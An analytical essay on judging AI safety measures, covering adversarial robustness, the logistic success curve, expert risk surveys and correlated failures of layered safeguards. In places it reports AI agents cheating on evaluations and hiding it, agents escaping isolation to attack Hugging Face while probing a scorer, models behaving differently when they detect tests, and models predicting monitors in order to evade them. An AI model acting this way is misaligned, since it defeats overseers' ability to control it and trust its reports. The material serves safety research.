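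Someone who quoted MIRI at length in reply pointed out that MIRI doesn't want to fight a superhuman adversary either. Under the non-adversarial principle, designers should never put themselves in that position. The same person attributed the difficulty to the strange, extreme situations that any powerful search can reach. One of the quotations, from Soares, described a program with a dozen vulnerabilities, none serious alone, which an attacker chains together to break in. Twelve flaws can form 4,095 combinations, so even careful testing of each flaw separately would leave almost all the combinations unexamined.

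Shah found this a helpful account of MIRI's view but expected useful AI to behave differently. He thought a system that kept ignoring common sense to pursue a simple goal would fail long before it reached human level. A system that was unsure what people wanted would also have reason to avoid extreme outcomes, because they suit only a few of the goals people might have. Shah expected failures to score badly in the calculation, so a stronger search would make them rarer. He also hoped that non-catastrophic failures would reveal the paths nobody had thought of.

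### How defences have fared under attack

The longest record of defences facing an actual search for failures comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to fool a model. Nicholas Carlini presented that record to alignment researchers as a warning in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk from about 2024. About ten years earlier, researchers had discovered that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier give it almost any label. In Carlini's example, a model correctly classified a picture of a cat with 88% confidence, then classified it as guacamole with 99% confidence after changes that people could barely see.

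Researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on the problem in ten years and, by Carlini's account, made very limited progress. Carlini retested one defence published that year at a leading computer security conference. The model classified 92% of ordinary images correctly, but only 5% of them under attack. The 8% error rate was a reasonable estimate for someone expecting ordinary images, but it was almost no help in predicting the 95% error rate that an attacker could achieve.

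Carlini knew people would say that weak papers are always easy to find, so he also looked at the best results on a standard image benchmark. They had improved steadily until 2020, which made him fairly optimistic at the time, but then levelled off for four years. He acknowledged that the field may have made the problem too hard by assuming an attacker with complete access to the model.

He expected defences for language models to be harder to test. He could find out within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, but he thought nobody knew how to do the same for a language model. However, text gives an attacker far fewer possibilities than an image, so defences might be easier to build.

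Making models larger won't necessarily solve the problem. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024) found that, without explicit defences, larger language models were little or no more robust than smaller ones, though they gained substantially more from adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples of attacks. Success rates for prompt injection had fallen by August 2025, but patient attackers still got through fairly often.

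This record is strong evidence for part of the critic's case. When something searches competently for failures, a good score on ordinary cases means little, and experts can overestimate their defences for years. The record doesn't show whether training produces an AI that would conduct such a search. Carlini's advice was close to Shah's and Pope's. He told alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require them to solve this one too, or else "you're going to lose".

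### Signs of search in recent systems

Evidence from the past two years supports both sides. In the August 2026 experiment with automated researchers, some agents cheated and a few tried to hide it, although nobody had trained them to be hostile to their supervisors. They were looking for high scores, and some ways of getting them broke the rules. The cheating was rare, but if cheating raises the score and nobody catches it, an organisation that picks the best of many attempts will find it more common among the attempts it selects than among all of them.

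Chen and colleagues' results on the tests that the agents didn't know about are more encouraging. The improvements remained on those tests, but they should have disappeared if training mostly taught models to exploit whatever measured them. Pope would expect this kind of result. However, the experiment covered known problems in small models, so it provides little evidence about systems that can reason about how people are evaluating them.

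Some models already behave differently, to some degree, when they recognise a test. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when they suppressed its awareness of being tested. This matters even if a model isn't trying to deceive anyone, because the test cases are no longer a random sample of the cases it will meet in use. Developers can therefore infer less from its failure rate in tests about how often it will fail in use.

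The most serious recent incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and published its findings in August. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them were communicating and about 700 joined the attack. METR found that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

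If METR is right, the incident fits Garrabrant's argument better than a story about a malicious machine. The agents broke through a real company's defences while searching for information that would help with a score. The incident also counts against any plan that trusts isolation to hold just because the agents have no grudge against anyone outside. But these agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, so they were already looking for weaknesses. The incident doesn't show that every model that writes emails or summarises documents has a similar tendency.

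### Which proposals face a search

Users start searching for gaps in defences against misuse, such as filters meant to stop jailbreaks, as soon as a model is available. Whether Pope is right about training makes little difference here. Anyone who relies on such a filter should ask how a determined person could get around it, and give little weight to its success rate in ordinary conversations.

When a method shapes a model's values during training, whether it fails is closer to a matter of chance, provided that developers don't keep adjusting the method until their tests find no problems. A change that lowers the share of misaligned models from 20% to 10% probably halves the risk from that source. The 10% estimate may be badly wrong, but no misaligned model is yet working to make it wrong. Expected-value calculations are best justified here, and Shlegeris's advice to argue about the distribution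 of models applies.

Monitoring can change from one to the other. Suppose that training has a 1% chance of producing a misaligned model, and that a monitor misses 5% of attempted sabotage in ordinary tests. If the model makes one attempt without knowing how the monitor will react, the risk is:

**0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05%**

A clumsy model can't search for the 5% of actions that the monitor misses, because its first attempt will probably fail and the developer can then shut it down. Defenders don't have this advantage against an attacker who can test stolen software at home. But a model that can predict which actions the monitor would flag can try only the others. The monitor's miss rate then approaches 100%, and since the first number in the calculation is unchanged, the total risk approaches 1%.

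Interpretability tools and behavioural tests can change in the same way. They can fairly sample a model's behaviour while the model doesn't know about them and developers keep them out of training. They become something to get around if developers train against their results, or if the model can work out what they detect. Training against them can have this effect even with a weak model, but whether a model can work out what they detect depends on how capable it is.

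Developers may have little warning of that second change. A monitor could miss 5% of sabotage through several generations of models that can't predict what it will catch, then miss nearly all of it in the first generation that can. The monitor's past record would look equally good whether or not a new model had this ability, so developers would have to test for it separately, and a model that recognises the test might hide the ability.

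## How much a partial improvement is worth when success is unlikely

In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), the philanthropist Amber returns to Coral, a security professional, with a question about a company she has invested in. The company has raised $100 million to build merchant drones that will fly around countries with weak markets, buying and selling things. Amber worries that somebody will trick the drones into handing out money. Mr. Topaz, who runs the project, thinks this won't happen because his team won't program the drones to give money to just anyone.

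Coral considers the project hopeless. She thinks a project this new needs a co-founder with full security mindset, since an adviser brought in by investors would have to win an argument over every precaution. Amber begs her not to give up, arguing that even raising the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10% "would be very valuable in expectation" to the people who need them.

Coral replies that effort often multiplies the odds of success instead of adding percentage points. She puts the odds at 1,000,000 to 1 against Mr. Topaz. With a lot of tact, she and Amber might get him to accept a few tips and make success five times as likely, improving the odds to 200,000 to 1 against. Rounded to one decimal place, his chance would still be 0.0%. If the project had started with a 15% chance, she thinks it could make a lot of sense to look for ways to raise that to 30% or 80%.

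Amber is judging by expected value, and Coral doesn't tell her to stop. She only denies that the ten points are available.

### Odds and the logistic curve

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If *p* is the chance of success:

**odds = p ÷ (1 − p)**

A 50% chance gives odds of 1, and a 99% chance gives odds of 99. If *x* is the natural logarithm of the odds, then:

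**p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)**

When equal amounts of effort multiply the odds by the same factor, they add the same amount to *x*. Plotting *p* against *x* gives the logistic success curve, an S shape that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Its slope at any point is:

**slope = p × (1 − p)**

The slope is 0.25 at a 50% chance of success, about 0.01 at 1% or 99%, and about 0.000001 at one in a million. The same small improvement therefore raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%, and about 250,000 times as much as at one in a million.

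Coral's fivefold improvement in the odds is too large to estimate its effect on the probability of success from the slope alone, so we calculate it from the odds. Starting from 1,000,000 to 1 against, the probability of success rises from 0.0001% to 0.0005%, a gain of 0.0004 percentage points. Starting from 15%, the odds rise from 15:85 to 75:85, which raises the probability to about 47%. Starting from 99%, the odds rise from 99:1 to 495:1, which raises the probability to about 99.8%. This last gain is only 0.8 percentage points, but it removes four-fifths of the remaining risk.

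Coral says that success often follows an S-shaped curve but doesn't derive it. That shape would make sense if a project succeeded whenever effort and luck together exceeded some threshold. When effort is far below the threshold, only extraordinary luck would be enough, so a bit more effort barely changes the chance of success. How flat the curve is in that region depends on how rare such luck is, which nobody has measured for alignment.

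A reader who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy doubted that security usually has a pass-or-fail threshold. Banks lose some money to fraud every year, treat it as a small cost, and spend much less on preventing it than Bruce Schneier would like. A slightly better system reduces those losses slightly. The logistic curve fits alignment only to the extent that catastrophe is all or nothing.

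Another reader described a medical equipment company that started with nobody who understood security and became reasonably good at it. The company made one of its development managers head of security, let him hire consultants, and sent him to training courses and hacker conferences. After some years he could tell good consultants from bad ones and hire real specialists. This is some evidence that an organisation can move off the flat part of the curve, but the company needed years and could survive some failures along the way.

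### How a low starting chance brings the standards together

In the running example, the monitoring scheme lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%. The chance of success rises from 80% to 85%, which raises the odds from 4 to about 5.7, a factor of about 1.4. If the scheme also multiplied the odds by 1.4 when the baseline risk was 99%, the chance of success would rise from 1% to 1.4%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points instead of 5. At Coral's odds of a million to one against success, the gain would be about 0.00004 points.

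An assessor who starts from a one-in-a-million chance of success will therefore give much the same advice as a critic who has found a way the scheme could fail. Both would take researchers off the project and look for a different plan, the assessor after multiplying probabilities and the critic after refusing to rely on something with a known hole. So some of the apparent dispute about standards is really about how hard alignment is. Two people who both judge by expected value will disagree about the scheme if one starts near an 80% chance of success and the other near zero.

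The verdicts still differ. With eight billion lives at stake, even 0.00004 percentage points is worth about 3,300 lives in expectation, so a monitor that uses only some computing power would be worth running. When the stakes are this high, a low starting chance rarely makes a safeguard that takes so little worthless, but it does make it a poor use of scarce people if they could work on something that starts on a steeper part of the curve. Coral's advice to Amber is mostly about where people are best used. She talks about triage, and when Amber asks what to do, she suggests that a different project, under somebody Schneier would vouch for, might do better.

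### Counting progress in log-odds

By April 2022, Yudkowsky thought humanity was at the bottom of the curve. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed closer to 50%, because effort mattered more then. He now proposed that people try to help humanity "die with dignity". He published this on April Fools' Day, but his pessimism was sincere.

Eliezer Yudkowsky measured dignity by the base-2 logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. A project that doubles a tiny chance of survival adds one bit of dignity, even if the chance still rounds to 0%. A fivefold improvement in the odds adds about 2.3 bits whatever the starting odds, and going from a million to one against to even odds adds about 20 bits.

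Measuring progress in log-odds gives credit to work that would count for almost nothing in an expected-value calculation. Suppose nine projects each multiply the odds of success by five, starting from a million to one against. The first project raises the chance of success by 0.0004 percentage points, while the ninth raises it by 38 points, from 28% to 66%. If the ninth project had come first, it would also have added only 0.0004 points. Log-odds give all nine projects the same credit, which seems fairer when success needs nearly all of them.

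Yudkowsky expected Chris Olah's interpretability research, which studies the inside of neural networks, to produce at best a speculative warning that managers would find reasons to ignore. He still thought humanity would die with more dignity if somebody had warned them. So even the best-known defender of the security standard credits partial work, though he doesn't expect it to be enough.

One reader of the post showed that log-odds make a poor final goal by comparing a guaranteed 0.5% chance of survival with a gamble that is equally likely to leave a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The gamble offers a 0.55% chance overall, so somebody who wants humanity to survive should take it. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32%, so somebody maximising log-odds would turn it down.

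The defence of using log-odds is that they are a rule of thumb for people who expect many more chances to improve the odds. A gambler who will play many rounds does better by staking a fraction of the bankroll each time than by risking everything on one good bet. If no later projects are coming, the early gains in log-odds, or "bits of dignity", save hardly anyone.

Jeffrey Ladish replied to Yudkowsky in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He found talk of dying demotivating, even assuming that doom is very likely and that people should maximise the log-odds of survival. "Play to your outs" comes from card games, where an "out" is a card that could still turn a losing hand into a winning one.

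### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Coral can tell Amber that the odds are a million to one because she is sure about Mr. Topaz. Few people can be that sure about alignment. Suppose that a pessimist is 90% confident that the odds are a million to one against, but gives a 10% probability to a world where success starts at 15%. The expected gain from a fivefold improvement is:

**0.90 × 0.0004 + 0.10 × 31.9 ≈ 3.2 percentage points**

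Almost all of the expected gain comes from the case that the pessimist considers unlikely. The pessimist would have to be about 99.97% sure that the starting chance is one in a million for the expected gain to fall below a hundredth of a percentage point. Someone with no strong opinion, who gave equal weight to starting chances of one in a million, 1%, 15%, 50% and 99%, would expect a gain of 14 percentage points.

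Amber makes a bad version of this argument. She says she is unlikely to win if everything Coral says is true, so perhaps she should just assume it's false. Coral can imagine doing that once in a lifetime, but people who do it once tend to do it every time they hear bad news. Somebody who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, is planning for a world that has a 0.1% chance of existing. The pessimist in the calculation avoids this mistake by including the 10% probability. It's reasonable to focus on the case where effort can make the most difference, as long as people remember how unlikely that case is.

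Owen Cotton-Barratt studied this kind of uncertainty in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. The model gives each problem a fixed difficulty, so that people solve it completely once they have spent a certain amount on it and not at all before then. For problems such as fusion power, nobody knows that amount even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt therefore spreads the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude. If *x* is the least that could plausibly be enough and *y* the most that anyone could need, the chance of success after spending *z* is:

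**log(z ÷ x) ÷ log(y ÷ x)**

Suppose alignment might take anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years. That range covers four factors of ten. If the amount required is equally likely to fall in each, every doubling of effort adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. If the field has already spent 1,000 researcher-years without success, three factors of ten remain, and the next doubling has a 10% chance of solving the problem. If there is only a 25% chance that the problem has a solution, that 10% becomes 2.5%.

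In this model Amber is right to count in percentage points, because each doubling adds the same number of points anywhere in the range. A follow-up by Cotton-Barratt covers whole research fields, where people work on many related problems. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses the same pattern to challenge people who dismiss a problem as 100 times less tractable than another. They must think that the other problem is unusually easy, that success doesn't depend on effort in this way, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the problem they dismiss. In Mr. Topaz's case, Coral thinks there is no feasible plan.

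The even spread is only an approximation. Cotton-Barratt expects it to fail when people know a minimum or maximum for the difficulty, for example because a slow, repetitive method is sure to work eventually. Cotton-Barratt warns against judging a whole problem by the first parts solved, since one sub-question may contain nearly all the difficulty and answering the others may barely help. Soares and Wentworth suspect that most alignment research leaves out that sub-question. The model also assumes that people would recognise a solution if they had one. If powerful AI arrives before the field has finished, only the effort spent by then counts.

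A record of failed proposals doesn't settle how hard the problem is. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who keeps brainstorming approaches to a problem without knowing its difficulty. An approach may fail because it was a bad idea or because the problem is hard. Critics who have rejected a dozen alignment proposals therefore have some reason to lower their estimate of the chance of success, but less than they would if all twelve had been good ideas.

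### A world that is either safe or doomed

Uncertainty can make partial work less valuable. The pessimist above gives success an overall chance of 1.5%. If the chance were 1.5% in every possible world, a fivefold improvement in the odds would raise it by 5.6 percentage points instead of 3.2. For a given overall chance, multiplying the odds helps less the more the chance of success varies between worlds.

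In the extreme case, the monitoring scheme hardly reduces the risk. Suppose there is an 80% probability that alignment is easy, with a 99.9% chance of success, and a 20% probability that it is nearly impossible, with a 0.1% chance. The overall risk of catastrophe is about 20%, as in the running example. If the scheme multiplies the odds of success by 1.4 in both scenarios, the risk falls by about 0.03 percentage points, compared with 5 in the original example. The reduction is so small because nearly all the risk comes from the scenario where alignment is nearly impossible, and the scheme raises the chance of success there only to about 0.14%.

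So an assessor can't judge how much the scheme is worth from the 20% figure without knowing whether it describes one moderately dangerous situation or a mixture of safe and hopeless ones. If it describes a mixture, research that shows which situation people are in could be worth far more than another safeguard, at least if developers would stop on learning that theirs was hopeless. In his exchange with Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah thought that views like this were rather exotic and that few people really hold them.

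### What experts estimate

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It asks them, among other things, for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the December 2024 survey, published in September 2026, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian financial news report. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

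The spread matters more here than the median. In Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the December 2024 quartiles are 1%, 10% and 25%, and the highest answers reach 100%. Only about 10% of the nearly 20,000 researchers invited responded, and the survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies because they now publish less. But AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of the question got similar answers in 2023, so small changes in wording don't seem to affect the answers much.

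Other surveys ask about quite different events, even when they arrive at the same number:

- In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June 2026, a catastrophe means that more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI causes one by 2100 at 10% if progress up to 2030 is rapid, and at 2% if it is slow.
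- Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner for his work on neural networks, gives a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone, potentially within a decade, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*
- NDTV also cites more than 270 experts who gave 10% for a much smaller disaster, one with over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They were asked about the next five years and told to assume no further safeguards.

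The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to work on the question together. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%.

These people weren't all estimating the same thing, but their figures give a rough idea of how much the value of partial work varies. The table uses each figure as the baseline risk and assumes that the monitoring scheme multiplies the odds of avoiding catastrophe by 1.4 in every case.

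| Baseline risk | Who gives a figure like this | Risk with the scheme | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | Sceptics in the joint project | 0.085% | 0.035 |
| 1% | Lower quartile, December 2024 | 0.71% | 0.29 |
| 10% | Median, December 2024 | 7.3% | 2.7 |
| 25% | Upper quartile, December 2024 | 19% | 6.0 |
| 90% | MIRI's research leadership, as a minimum | 86% | 3.6 |
| 99% | Hypothetical | 98.6% | 0.4 |

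Somebody who puts the risk at 10% would value the scheme about as much as somebody who puts it at 90%. Coral's argument applies only when the risk is much closer to certain, so it matters a lot whether MIRI's "above 90%" means 91% or 99.99%. The scheme also does very little for people who think the risk is tiny, so confident optimists and confident pessimists both have reason to find it unimpressive. The middle half of the researchers, whose risk estimates run from 1% to 25%, would value it at 0.3 to 6 percentage points.

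These reductions are upper limits if respondents were thinking of a mixture of safe and doomed worlds, which the surveys didn't ask about. Some low estimates may also assume that governments will restrict AI before it becomes dangerous, as one of Hanania's readers pointed out.

The assumption that everyone would accept the factor of 1.4 is weaker still. People who think alignment is very hard usually also expect a capable model to get past the monitor. If they thought the scheme improved the odds by only 5%, it would reduce a baseline risk of 90% by less than half a percentage point, rather than 3.6. They can therefore think the scheme is nearly useless without believing that humanity is near the bottom of the curve.

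## Whether several imperfect safeguards add up

Every known safeguard has gaps, so developers use several at once in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. Nuclear plants, for example, have surveillance systems and emergency plans as well as equipment designed not to fail. Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers increasingly combine safety training with filters on what users type and what the model answers.

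People usually explain the idea with the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason proposed to explain accidents in complex systems. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, the holes are its weaknesses, and harm gets through only when holes in every slice line up. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) diagrams AI safeguards this way. In Reason's model, according to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes open and close at random. But one cause can also open holes in several slices at once. If a hospital cuts its night staff, the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse may all be too tired to notice the same wrong dose.

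### How a shared condition changes the sum

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this matters with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is:

**0.1^10 = 0.0000000001, or 10^−10**

If the safeguards always fail under the same conditions, the chance is still 10%, and nine of the ten add nothing.

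Real safeguards probably lie somewhere in between. Let's say there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats every safeguard, and that otherwise they fail independently about 9.1% of the time, so that each still fails 10% of the time overall. The chance that *n* safeguards all fail is then:

**0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0909^n**

| Number of safeguards | Independent | 1% shared condition | Always fail together |
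|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% | 10% |

The second safeguard is still worth adding, since it cuts the risk from 10% to 1.8%. The third lowers it by another 0.7 percentage points, and the fourth by only 0.07. With three safeguards in place, finding and removing the shared condition would lower the risk from 1.1% to less than 0.1%, about 15 times the reduction from a fourth safeguard. Even halving the chance of the shared condition would lower the risk more than adding any number of further safeguards.

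A developer who tests each safeguard separately will measure a 10% failure rate in all three columns. To tell the columns apart, the developer has to test the safeguards together. Even 300 tests without a joint failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that such failures happen less than 1% of the time. The tests would also have to include the shared condition as often as real use does, which is hard to arrange if nobody has thought of that condition.

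A jump in what AI systems can do could plausibly cause several safeguards to fail together. In his critique *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that greater capability may make safety methods stop working just as it makes failures much more dangerous. A model that can predict how a monitor will react might also be able to predict how several other safeguards will react.

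### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung told Foom, a science journalism site, that there had been little systematic thinking about what defence in depth means for AI. He and Mai began that work by looking for failure modes that several alignment techniques share. A failure mode here is a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing.

They chose seven techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual training on human ratings, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of the raters with an AI that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will surpass it. Another technique is debate between AI systems. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns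 from the combined result. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains the world and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals.

The table gives Dung and Mai's verdicts. "Yes" means that the technique may fail under that condition.

| Technique | High cost | Extreme or sudden capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation as hard as the task | Dangerous generalisation |
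|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

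The first column concerns techniques that developers may not use because they are too expensive or reduce performance too much. RLHF and RLAIF are already part of ordinary training, and adding weak-to-strong generalisation or representation engineering would involve little expense or loss of performance. Iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task, and Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Dung and Mai couldn't decide about debate because they knew of no leading model that uses it.

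RLHF fails for very capable AI because raters can't reward correct answers that they don't understand. An AI supervisor might do better, but it may be too weak to supervise a new generation of models that is far ahead of it. Debate is supposed to work on superhuman systems, though Dung and Mai point out that gorillas couldn't reliably judge a debate between humans. They expect representation engineering to keep working because it acts directly on the parts of a network that drive its behaviour. With iterated amplification, the person who divides up the tasks controls which skills the AI learns. The techniques that rely on feedback or a judge also fail if checking work is about as hard as doing it.

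A model that becomes deceptive early could pretend to share its developers' goals throughout RLHF, RLAIF or weak-to-strong training. It might also fool representation engineering, which developers apply only after the model has acquired its abilities. In a debate, the opponent can expose the deception, and some mathematical results suggest that honest debaters win under idealised assumptions. But two debaters might collude against their judge, a problem that can't affect RLHF or representation engineering because collusion needs a second AI.

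Researchers recently discovered emergent misalignment, in which models trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code began to misbehave in unrelated areas too. Dung and Mai think this could happen to any model that has gone through ordinary pretraining, the first stage of learning from large amounts of data. They make an exception for representation engineering, which might suppress the internal patterns responsible. The last column covers models that behave well in training but not in new situations. This is a danger for every technique except Scientist AI, which doesn't depend on training a model to behave well.

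### What Dung and Mai recommend

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. These three techniques are the easiest for developers to add to their present methods, but a developer who used all three would have safeguards with nearly the same failure modes. The only failure mode that debate and representation engineering definitely share is dangerous generalisation. Scientist AI shares no definite failure mode with RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation or RLHF, but that helps little if its cost means that nobody builds it.

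Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on the cheap techniques is very risky. They recommend research on fitting debate into ordinary training, with representation engineering as an extra layer. They also want publicly funded projects to work on Scientist AI and iterated amplification, since companies that fear falling behind probably won't pay for them. They consider Scientist AI the more tractable of the two because it doesn't depend on human annotations. They call for more research on generalisation and for political action to make developers more willing to accept the cost of safety.

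Another recommendation is that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual failure modes, even if it fails more often than the alternatives. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. One possible addition fails only 5% of the time, but always when the existing safeguard also fails, so both fail 5% of the time. Another fails 30% of the time but independently of the existing safeguard, so both fail only 3% of the time. The second addition makes the safer pair, even though it fails six times as often by itself.

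All of these verdicts are theoretical judgements, and Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory. Their explanations also differ from their table in places. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to both deception and collusion, which would give it four failure modes instead of two and weaken the case for funding it. They describe extreme capability as a definite failure mode of Scientist AI, though the table lists it as unclear.

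Even a perfectly accurate table of this kind wouldn't show how often safeguards fail together. Suppose two techniques fail only under a condition that arises 10% of the time, and each fails in half of those cases. They would fail together 5% of the time if they failed in the same cases, or 2.5% of the time if their failures were independent within the condition. Two techniques that each fail 5% of the time and have no condition in common would fail together only 0.25% of the time. The analysis also leaves out monitoring, safety testing and government controls, which may have quite different weaknesses from training techniques.

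### Measurements from 2026

Software engineers have long known that people working independently can still make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The paper also cites evidence that AI models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

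Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for what such similarity costs. If two safeguards fail at rates *p* and *q* on the same inputs, and their failures have a correlation of *r*, the chance that both fail is:

**pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))**

When two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the chance that both fail is 1% plus 9% times the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%. The 1% shared condition in the earlier example corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.09, so even a correlation that looks negligible can remove most of the protection that ten safeguards would give if they failed independently.

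Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured correlations much higher than that. The study tested safeguards on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which should be blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that looked for suspicious patterns in the text, and the others were AI models acting as judges. Two Claude judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Together they would have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%. The rules missed 13.4% alone and 1.3% when combined with one of those judges, close to the 1.4% that independence would predict.

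Yang also calculated how many independent layers would perform as well as each combination. If sending an action to a human counts as a miss, two judges performed as well as about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and four judges as well as about 1.65. The rules combined with one judge performed as well as about two. Using judges from different companies helped little.

A safeguard's performance on its own was a poor predictor of how much it added to the others. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's own misses by 20%, but they caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions, yet it stopped two or three that each panel had missed.

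This supports Dung and Mai's preference for techniques that fail differently, at least when nobody is attacking. Yang's test actions didn't adapt to the safeguards, and an attacker who knew the rules could write a dangerous action that matched none of them. The default rules missed 53% in a collection of actions they weren't designed for. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but the data weren't enough to prove that they were independent.

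Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around a language model against attackers that adapted. They found that no two safeguards' failures were measurably more alike than the results of running the same attack twice on the unprotected model. Much of the similarity arose because it is easier to get a model to comply with some harmful requests than with others. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the correlation among the six weaker safeguards. So replacing one safeguard with a very different one may not help much if the same cases are hard for all of them.

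One safeguard provided nearly all the protection. It let only 3% of attacks succeed, but that figure rose to 19% with a second kind of attack. Estimates based on the separate layers put the full stack's rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests at 60%, but the actual rate was 83%. Anyone judging the stack by expected value has to count those refusals against it.

### Many weak defences or one that holds

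Defenders of the security standard think many weak safeguards cannot replace one that works. Yudkowsky's example of seven keys hidden on one disk illustrates correlated failure. Assigning each safeguard a fixed chance of failure may also be misleading when the opponent is capable. If ten safeguards each stop attackers only up to skill level 5, an attacker at level 6 gets through all ten, but a single safeguard that holds up to level 7 would stop that attacker.

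Attackers gain even more if they can break the layers one at a time. Suppose five layers each independently let through half of all attempts. An attacker who learns only whether a whole attempt succeeded will need 32 attempts on average, while one who can practise against each layer separately will need about ten. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite an attack by McKenzie and colleagues that defeated a series of safeguards this way.

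Dung and Mai reply that no single technique is reliable enough for catastrophic risks, because every technique depends on fallible people and equipment. But some of their evidence also casts doubt on layering. They cite an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a backdoor, a hidden bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Adversarial training, RLHF and training on examples of good answers all failed to remove it, even in combination.

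With the 1% shared condition, ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time fail together 1.0% of the time, so they are no better than a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time. If somebody knows how to build that stronger safeguard, it is probably the better choice, with a few of the weaker ones as backups, which Yudkowsky accepts. The two sides disagree about what to do when nobody can build it. In that case, the weaker safeguards may still be worth having, even if they aren't good enough to justify deployment.

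Expected-value calculations can go badly wrong if they assume that safeguards fail independently, though the standard doesn't require that assumption. In the running example, the monitoring scheme leaves a 15% risk of catastrophe. Two more safeguards that each removed a quarter of the remaining risk would bring it down to 8.4%. But if 12 of the 15 percentage points come from models that can get past any safeguard of this type, the new safeguards can reduce only the other three, and the risk falls to just 13.7%. An assessor who uses that figure will be nearly as disappointed with the combined safeguards as the critic is.

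### Rare failures over very many uses

Großmann's warning that rare failures add up applies even to a very good stack. Imagine that ten safeguards really are independent and fail together only once in ten billion uses. With a billion uses a day, the expected number of failures is:

**10^−10 × 10^9 = 0.1 a day**

That is one failure every ten days. Großmann adds that an AI able to copy itself could spread a single failure to many systems, and that competition may favour behaviour that improves performance but weakens alignment. Even an accurately measured failure rate could therefore later be too low.

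How much this matters depends on how much harm a failure does. If a failure only produces a bad answer, one every ten days is acceptable for most purposes, and Großmann agrees that many applications don't need perfect behaviour. But that rate would be too high if a single failure could start a catastrophe. Keeping the risk of catastrophe below 1% a year would require fewer than about three failures in every 10^14 uses.

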